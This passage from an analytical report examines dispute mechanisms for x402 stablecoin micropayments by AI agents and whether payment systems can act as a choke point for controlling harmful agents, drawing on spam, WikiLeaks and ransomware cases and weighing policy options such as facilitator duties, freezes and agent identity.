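Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) describes a contract that holds a payment for a fixed period while an arbiter handles complaints. The arbiter can only return the money to an address the buyer chose or let the seller withdraw it early for an agreed fee. After the period ends, the seller can collect any payment that hasn't been refunded.

The arbiter could still cheat by buying from a seller through a second address and approving its own refund. Honest arbitration is also expensive. If a person earns $30 an hour and spends five minutes on a complaint, the decision costs $2.50, which is 250 times the price of a one-cent purchase.

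The contract has to look up each payment separately, so collecting 100 payments costs the seller about ten times as much as collecting ten, even if the total amount is the same. Circle published the code as research and gave no usage figures. Fortytwo's *Escrow Lifecycle* describes a simpler contract for one network's x402 payments, which returns the money to the buyer after a time limit if nobody has released the funds. This contract needs no arbiter, but it protects the buyer only against non-delivery.

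### Delivering only after payment settles

A seller can wait for settlement before handing over the product. Coinbase, for example, tells sellers using its checkout to serve the item only once the checkout is complete. Waiting requires no extra transaction and adds about a second on Base. Software makes the decision, so nobody has to pay for a dispute.

The order of events protects the seller much more than the buyer. Ling and colleagues also mention A402, a proposed replacement for x402 that uses protected hardware to tie payment to the service being carried out. That would help a buyer whose seller never did the work, but it wouldn't show that the seller's data was true.

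### Reputation and deposits

A public record of bad sellers could replace part of the information card networks get from chargebacks. ERC-8004, the register of AI agents on several blockchains, lets anyone leave a rating. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected more than 150,000 ratings on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026.

The records show that about 99% of the ratings on Base came without evidence of a payment or a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that most x402 payments on Base use. The researchers traced where reviewers' wallets got their first funds and, on that indirect evidence, flagged 90.6% of Base reviewers as probably coordinated. Removing their ratings left 87% of rated agents with no ratings.

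Nobody decides whether a rating is fair. A rating costs about 0.27 cents on Base, and one is typically enough to raise an agent's average above 90 out of 100. An honest buyer would pay the same amount to complain about a one-cent purchase and get nothing back.

Deposits could give sellers something to lose. ERC-8004 includes a plan for validators to put up money, repeat an agent's work and report whether it was right. Repeating the work could cost as much as the original purchase, and this part of the standard wasn't running on any of the three blockchains by May 2026. Ling and colleagues sketch a deposit that buyers would forfeit for wasting a seller's computing, but they haven't built it. They warn that any such scheme needs a way to stop people from creating new identities.

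| Substitute | Who decides | Extra cost on a one-cent payment | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escrow | The party with power to release the money | One more transaction, about 0.17 cents or more | Offered by Coinbase; rare in its catalogue in June 2026 |
| Refund contract | An arbiter | The same, plus about $2.50 if a person reviews it | Published code; no usage figures from Circle |
| Delivery after settlement | Software | About a second of waiting | In Coinbase's checkout |
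| Ratings | Nobody; readers judge for themselves | About 0.27 cents to leave a rating | Over 150,000 ratings, few with proof of payment |
| Deposits and repeated work | Validators | Up to the cost of the work again | Not running by May 2026 |

An owner who wants chargebacks can use a debit card funded with stablecoins, though card fees then apply. According to Eco, a vendor of stablecoin services, such cards keep the Visa or Mastercard dispute rights.

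### Are disputes over cents worth having?

A buyer who pays a cent for a bad weather record can stop using that seller, and getting the cent back isn't worth five minutes. Mohammadkhani and colleagues take this view of small web requests and call instant and irreversible payment "the right design for data, tools and inference". Cards wouldn't do better, because Stripe won't accept a one-cent charge.

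The argument is weaker when many payments go wrong together. Suppose a data company's software breaks and answers 10,000 one-cent requests with last year's prices. The records look normal, so the agents keep buying and lose $100 in total.

If one shop owner's agent made all 10,000 purchases, the owner's $100 loss would be large enough to justify a complaint. A $50 daily cap would have halved it. If the owner had bought $100 of credit by card, the card issuer could have considered a single dispute over the full amount. Splitting the purchase into x402 payments removes that option. The owner might also lose far more than $100 by setting prices from old data, but a chargeback wouldn't cover that either.

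If 10,000 owners lost a cent each, probably none would complain. Deciding 10,000 complaints separately at $2.50 each would cost $25,000, although the total loss is only $100. A reviewer could instead treat the payments as one case and check a random sample of 20 records for $50, half the loss. If all 20 were wrong, the reviewer could be 95% confident that at least 86% of the batch was wrong. With 100,000 bad payments, the same check would cost only 5% of the loss.

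Stablecoins make the refund itself easier than cash would. Anyone can read the list of paying addresses on the blockchain, so buyers don't need to come forward. At 0.17 cents per transfer, refunding 10,000 addresses would cost about $17. But Circle notes that a buyer whose money sits in a company's wallet may need the refund sent to a particular address.

Somebody would still have to notice the pattern. An optional x402 feature, off by default in Coinbase's software, lets a seller sign its offers and receipts, which gives each buyer evidence of what the seller promised. A facilitator could then collect complaints that include a signed receipt and look for sellers with too many.

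A facilitator that dropped sellers when complaints reached 1.5% of sales would be open to abuse, because a rival could buy 150 of the 10,000 records for $1.50 and complain about every one. Card complaints come from accounts that banks have opened for identified customers, whereas a buyer on x402 can use any number of unnamed addresses.

Holding the money back may be more practical. Ling and colleagues suggest spreading the cost of an escrow over a session of purchases. If a contract held all 10,000 payments as one sum for a day, two transactions costing about 0.34 cents would cover the full $100, instead of fees taking a third of each cent. An agent that discovered the old prices within the day could ask for its share back. Whoever controlled the contract would still have to decide whether the complaint was fair, and a seller who didn't want to wait could keep asking for ordinary x402 payments.

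## Do these payments undercut payment systems as a choke point for AI agents?

A wallet limit works only if the owner wants it, and a freeze usually comes too late to catch a small balance. An identity check at the on-ramp misses money that the agent earns, and a seller can send a refused payment through another facilitator. These are gaps in individual controls, but governments and companies have also used payment systems as a choke point, stopping a whole line of business by cutting off its money. Whoever controlled AI agents' payments could stop a harmful agent without knowing where its software runs or who started it.

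### What a choke point needs

A payment system has to meet five conditions to work this way:

- Nearly all of the activity pays through it.
- Few enough companies run it that an authority can reach them all.
- Those companies can tell the payments worth stopping from the rest.
- They act on what they see, whether because of law, fines or their own interest.
- The people they cut off have no quick and cheap substitute.

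If a substitute exists, some of the activity moves to it instead of stopping. This is called displacement, and three earlier cases give a rough idea of how much to expect.

### Spam and three banks

In 2011, a group of computer scientists traced email spam from the links in the messages to the delivery of the goods. They ordered medicines, replica watches and pirated software from the advertised sites, and identified the bank that took the payment for the seller in 76 purchases. These purchases involved only 13 banks, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95% of the goods that the spam advertised.

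The sellers relied on other concentrated services too. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses. But a new web address could cost less than a dollar, and a seller could rent another server on demand. Opening a new account for taking cards took days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no middleman who would do it in under five days. Four months later, many sellers still used the same banks. Most of those that had switched went to other banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

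The researchers suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the listed banks. A modest number of undercover purchases could update the list faster than a seller could find another bank. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

A 2012 follow-up examined what happened when banks closed such accounts after brand owners complained through the card networks. Some sellers of pirated software gave up. Others made a slow and expensive move to the few banks that would still take them, and began screening new customers to keep out test buyers, which presumably cost them real sales.

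That result depended on how hard it was to get a new bank account. An x402 seller can create a new blockchain address for free in seconds, so blocking its address is more like blocking a spammer's web address than a spammer's bank account. A list of bad sellers would go out of date unless it named the people or companies behind the addresses.

### The WikiLeaks blockade

In late 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables. Within weeks PayPal, Mastercard, Visa, Western Union and Bank of America stopped handling payments to it, without a court order. WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that it had lost 95% of its income, and it suspended publishing to raise money. The figure comes from WikiLeaks, which had a reason to make the blockade look severe.

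WikiLeaks started accepting bitcoin in June 2011, but few people owned any then, and someone giving $20 seldom learns a new payment system to do it. The blockade therefore moved little of the money to bitcoin at first, although anyone could use it.

The WikiLeaks case also shows the drawback of a strong choke point. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything, and the people running it had no quick way to appeal. Iceland's Supreme Court did not order Visa's local partner to reopen payments to the company that collected the donations until April 2013. Companies able to cut off a harmful agent everywhere could do the same to an agent whose owner had only annoyed someone powerful.

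### Ransomware

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Early gangs often took prepaid vouchers, which kept the sums small. In 2013, CryptoLocker ransoms were typically about $300, payable by voucher or in bitcoin. Bitcoin payments had no such limit. In May 2021, the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million.

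Many ransomware victims had never used crypto, but they learned quickly because not paying was worse. Banks and card networks lost the power to refuse these payments, though some control survived. The FBI obtained a private key and recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin Colonial had paid within about a month. In September 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned Suex, an exchange, saying that over 40% of its known business was with illicit actors. Ransom payments continued after both steps, and Chainalysis estimated that they passed $1 billion in 2023.

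| Case | Who controlled the money | Who had to change how they paid | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam-advertised goods | Three banks, for 95% of the goods | Customers, who expected to use cards | Some sellers quit and others found one of the few remaining banks |
| WikiLeaks | A handful of card and transfer companies | Donors giving small sums | Income fell by 95%, by its own account |
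| Ransomware | At first voucher companies, later exchanges | Victims under pressure | Payments moved to crypto and grew |

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how willing the payer was to change payment methods. An agent is more like the ransomware victim than the donor, because its owner changes the method once, in software, and the agent has no habits to overcome. The obstacle is that an agent can pay only in ways that sellers accept, and most of what people buy online is still sold through a card checkout.

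### Are agents leaving the card networks?

x402 payments add up to very little compared with card payments. Ling and colleagues counted about 186 million x402 payments worth $53 million on Base and Solana over 280 days to June 2026. Visa reported $17 trillion in payments and cash withdrawals for its 2025 financial year, so its network moves $53 million in under 100 seconds. Visa cards make 186 million transactions in about five hours. Even this comparison overstates x402's size, because much of its traffic is operators paying themselves. Hodge's higher estimate of payments that appear to come from agents, $1.9 million over 16 months, equals less than four seconds of Visa's volume.

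x402's own website gave a much larger count. According to *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026), on 9 August it displayed 75.41 million transactions and $24.24 million for the previous 30 days, from about 94,000 buyers. That is nearly four times the average month in the count by Ling and colleagues. It fits the peak of late 2025, when Wang and colleagues saw up to 3.5 million payments in a day, better than it fits the summer of 2026, so the site may have been showing old figures. If the number was right, a month of x402 still amounted to 45 seconds of Visa.

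None of this measures how much agents spend by card, and there seems to be no public total. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected the number to double in the coming months. Agents may already spend far more by card than through x402, but the partner count doesn't show whether they do.

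The card networks have joined x402. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe were among the members when the x402 Foundation began work in July under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects (Dautner, 2026, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*). Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, joined in September (PYMNTS, 2026, *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments*). PayPal followed on 10 November.

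Membership doesn't let any of them refuse a payment. EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026) explains that the board handles marketing, business oversight and the budget, while a separate committee handles the technology. Members can still influence what an x402 message contains. If the protocol gained a standard field for an agent's credentials, or a signature that covered the item on sale, wallet companies and facilitators would have more information for judging a payment, though sellers would still decide whether to require it.

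The foundation also wants x402 to carry cards, though Dautner notes that its announcement didn't include a definitive list of the payment methods that work. Visa seems furthest along. InsumerModel, a vendor of wallet checks, quotes Cuy Sheffield, the head of Visa Crypto Labs, as saying that "verified agents with cards on file" can buy from sellers that use x402. A seller that takes both cards and USDC gets more customers but weakens the card issuer's veto, because an agent whose card is declined may be able to pay in stablecoins instead.

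### Which card controls the networks are bringing across

On 10 June, Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, which is designed for payments as small as fractions of a cent, with more than 30 partners, including Coinbase, Stripe and Cloudflare (Mastercard, 2026). *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece, which ordinary card fees make impractical.

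Each agent gets a credential that other companies can recognise. Mastercard combines this with Verifiable Intent, a cryptographic record of what the user authorised. The Defiant's *Visa Bets on Agentic Commerce With CLI Payment Tool for AI Agents* says Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. The business that owns the agent sets rules and spending limits, and software enforces them. Mastercard promises guaranteed settlement by card, bank account or stablecoin. In its example, a florist gives an agent a budget, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting and images from several suppliers.

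The guarantee replaces part of the protection a seller loses when no card issuer backs the payment. Its value to the buyer is less clear, because Mastercard doesn't explain how an owner would dispute a stablecoin payment, who bears a loss under the guarantee, or what the service costs. One partner, t54 Labs, mentions evidence for chargebacks, so a dispute process may follow.

Visa has taken two approaches. On the same day in June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported a plan to let OpenAI's agents buy things for users. Users would set caps, restrict sellers and require approvals, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. The plan would extend almost all card controls to purchases made by agents.

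The other approach keeps much less. Visa's experimental Visa CLI, which first appeared in March 2026, let agents pay for web services by card. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported on 22 November that a new version no longer uses the card for payment. According to Faisal's *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (2026), the owner enters a Visa card and confirms a one-time code with the bank, and Visa then lists the agent's public key in a directory that businesses can consult. The agent spends OUSD, a stablecoin from Stripe's subsidiary Bridge, which only the owner can add or withdraw. One account can have up to 25 agents, each with its own key and spending limits.

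| Card control | Visa and OpenAI's plan | Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines | Visa's agent wallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each agent |
| Limits on which sellers | Yes | The owner sets authorisation rules | Not described |
| Link from agent to owner | The user's payment account | A credential for each agent | A card check with the owner's bank |
| Fraud checks | Visa | Promised as part of the network's controls | Not described |
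| Chargebacks | Yes | No procedure described | Not described |

According to Faisal, Visa says the card check isn't a full identity check or sanctions screening. But it does reach agents that the on-ramp can miss. Agents in this wallet can earn OUSD by making adverts or music for customers, and the directory ties that income to a cardholder even though nobody bought the OUSD on an exchange. The wallet is open by invitation to approved US accounts, so for now it covers very few agents.

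Chargebacks may be the hardest control to move outside the card networks. Visa points out that its chargeback time limits and evidence rules assume one clear order placed at human speed. If an agent pays a second agent that has already paid a third, "there's no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong".

### A brake that covers the spending and misses the harm

Suppose 95% of agents' spending goes through cards, hosted wallets and other services that can refuse a payment, and 5% goes through wallets and sellers outside their reach. Nobody has measured the real share. Even at 95%, how much harm these services stop depends on how many of the harmful agents use them.

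Let c be the share of harmful spending that sits on the controlled services, e the share of it that the brake catches, and d the share of the caught spending that comes back through the uncontrolled 5%. Treating every harmful dollar as equally bad:

harm stopped = c × e × (1 − d)

The table sets e at 90%, which is generous.

| Where the harmful agents are | c | d | Harm stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
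| Spread like everyone else, and blocked agents give up | 95% | 0% | 86% |
| Spread like everyone else, but half the blocked spending returns | 95% | 50% | 43% |
| Four-fifths already outside the controlled services | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| Four-fifths outside, and half the blocked spending returns | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| All outside | 0% | n/a | 0% |

The brake covers 95% of spending in every row. The first row describes accidents fairly well, because the owner of a deceived agent didn't choose a payment method based on its controls and would welcome the refusal. The lower rows describe people who set out to do harm. If half of all harm came from accidents, as in the first row, and half from deliberate misuse, as in the fourth, the brake would stop about 47% of it. Policymakers can therefore reasonably disagree about the value of 95% coverage, depending on whether they worry about confused shopping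 agents or criminals.

Only 5% of spending is uncontrolled, which helps a little by limiting how much harmful spending can avoid controls. If 10% of all spending were harmful, at least half of that would have to stay on controlled services unless the uncontrolled share grew. If 2% were harmful, all of it could move to uncontrolled services, where it would make up 40% of spending. Sellers might notice and stop accepting uncontrolled payments, but they would then turn away $3 of honest business for every $2 of harmful business.

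### Open payments, new gatekeepers and old accounts

One view is that open payments have defeated the choke point. According to The Defiant, Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong has made part of the case by noting that AI agents can own crypto wallets but can't open bank accounts. That is a real change from 2011 for an operator who wants to avoid refusal, because the spammers then had to find a willing bank.

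But an agent that can pay anyone who accepts x402 can't yet buy much. When Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's catalogue, its 25,163 listings on Base pointed to only 811 receiving addresses, of which 249 had ever taken in $10 or more. Of 910 web hosts, 474 still answered with a request for payment. Other sellers exist outside the catalogue, and the number could grow fast with Visa, Google and Amazon backing the protocol. For now, though, the shortage of things to buy restrains these agents more than most of the controls designed for that purpose.

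Others argue that control has moved to new companies. This view also has good support, since Circle alone issues USDC and a few facilitators handle most payments. But concentration is only one of the five conditions. Circle generally waits for an order, and a seller can replace its facilitator, so neither Circle nor a facilitator can reliably stop a $50 agent.

Their position could also weaken. Visa's wallet uses OUSD on the Tempo blockchain, where Circle has no say, and each new stablecoin adds another company for an authority to persuade.

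The third view is that cards were never a choke point for agents. An agent normally uses an API key to access a cloud service or an AI model, and the service bills the owner's account each month or deducts from prepaid credit. The card issuer sees only the monthly charge or the top-up. The Block's *Visa Crypto Labs rolls out command line tool for AI bot payments* presents the first Visa CLI as a way for agents to pay without managing these keys, which shows how common the keys were. Agents can also do a lot without paying anyone, by using free services or an AI model that runs on their owner's computer.

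This last view seems the most persuasive on coverage. The company behind an API key has an account with the customer, sees every request and can cancel the key. That is a better control than a card decline, because the company knows what the agent is doing with its service. But a seller that switches from accounts to x402 gives up much of that control, because it can only refuse a wallet address.

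So x402 weakens control, mainly by replacing accounts. This matters most where a stranger could misuse what the seller offers, such as rented servers or bulk email.

### Duties on facilitators

Regulators could require facilitators to identify sellers, screen the paying and receiving addresses, and report suspicious patterns. The leading facilitators are companies that an authority can find, and the checks would immediately cover most current traffic.

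Ling and colleagues found that the catalogue's receiving addresses that had ever been paid had median lifetime takings of $3.96, so a $5 identity check would cost more than the typical paid address had ever received. A threshold would avoid this, since only 97 of the 624 paid addresses had taken in $100 or more, but to be effective it would have to apply to a seller's combined takings.

Checks on every payment would also have to be very cheap. The same researchers estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base. A one-cent check on each payment would have added almost $1.4 million, nearly four times as much. Simple automatic rules, such as refusing payments from an address to itself, would cost far less.

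Sellers could easily avoid processors that have a duty to check payments, because x402 lets sellers submit payments themselves. A law could extend the duty to those sellers, but that would cover every small website that takes stablecoins. Limiting the duty to companies that process payments for others seems more workable, but it would miss the sellers most determined to avoid checks.

### Fast temporary freezes

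A second option is a temporary freeze that would lapse after, say, 48 hours unless a court extended it. It would help most in thefts like Drift's.

Wrong freezes are the main drawback, so a person should check each one. A check that takes an hour and costs $30 would use up 60% of a $50 balance but only 0.6% of a $5,000 one. A minimum balance would therefore make sense, and it would exclude most small agents from the policy. A holder whose $5,000 is wrongly frozen for two days loses about a dollar in interest at 4%. A business that can't pay its suppliers could lose far more, and the law would have to specify who compensates it. The law would also need to penalize false reports, or competitors could easily use them to freeze each other's funds.

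Temporary freezes are therefore worth having for large pools of money, but shouldn't figure much in plans to control agents one by one.

### Identity for agents

The remaining option is to make it harder to start again under a new name. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a cryptographic way for sellers to distinguish Visa-approved agents from malicious bots. Because the wallet allows up to 25 agents per account, a directory that removed a cardholder could cut off all of that account's agents from every seller that checks the directory. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that financial markets are built around responsibility and enforceability, and an unnamed address offers little of either.

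Blocking an identity works only if it is hard to replace. In the early 2010s, researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for roughly $5,000, then used them to train software that recognised others made the same way. Twitter suspended millions of fake accounts. Right afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when delivered, but two weeks later only 50% were. An identity verified with a card should be harder to mass-produce than a Twitter account, though a criminal can still use a stolen card or pay someone to lend their name.

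This kind of check also burdens honest users. Visa's trial excludes prepaid cards, corporate cards and banks that can't complete the check. If a credential like this became compulsory for every purchase, people without an eligible card would lose access, and each small purchase would leave a record tied to a name.

A narrower rule looks like a better trade-off. It would require sellers of services that strangers can use to harm third parties, such as rented servers and bulk email, to know who is behind an agent. Sellers of weather readings would be exempt. The rule would cover API keys and prepaid credit as well as stablecoins, so changing the payment method wouldn't avoid it. Lawmakers would have to decide which services to list and keep the list current, and a seller in a country without the rule could still serve anyone. But that seller would need servers and an internet connection, and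 the rule might reach the companies that supply them.
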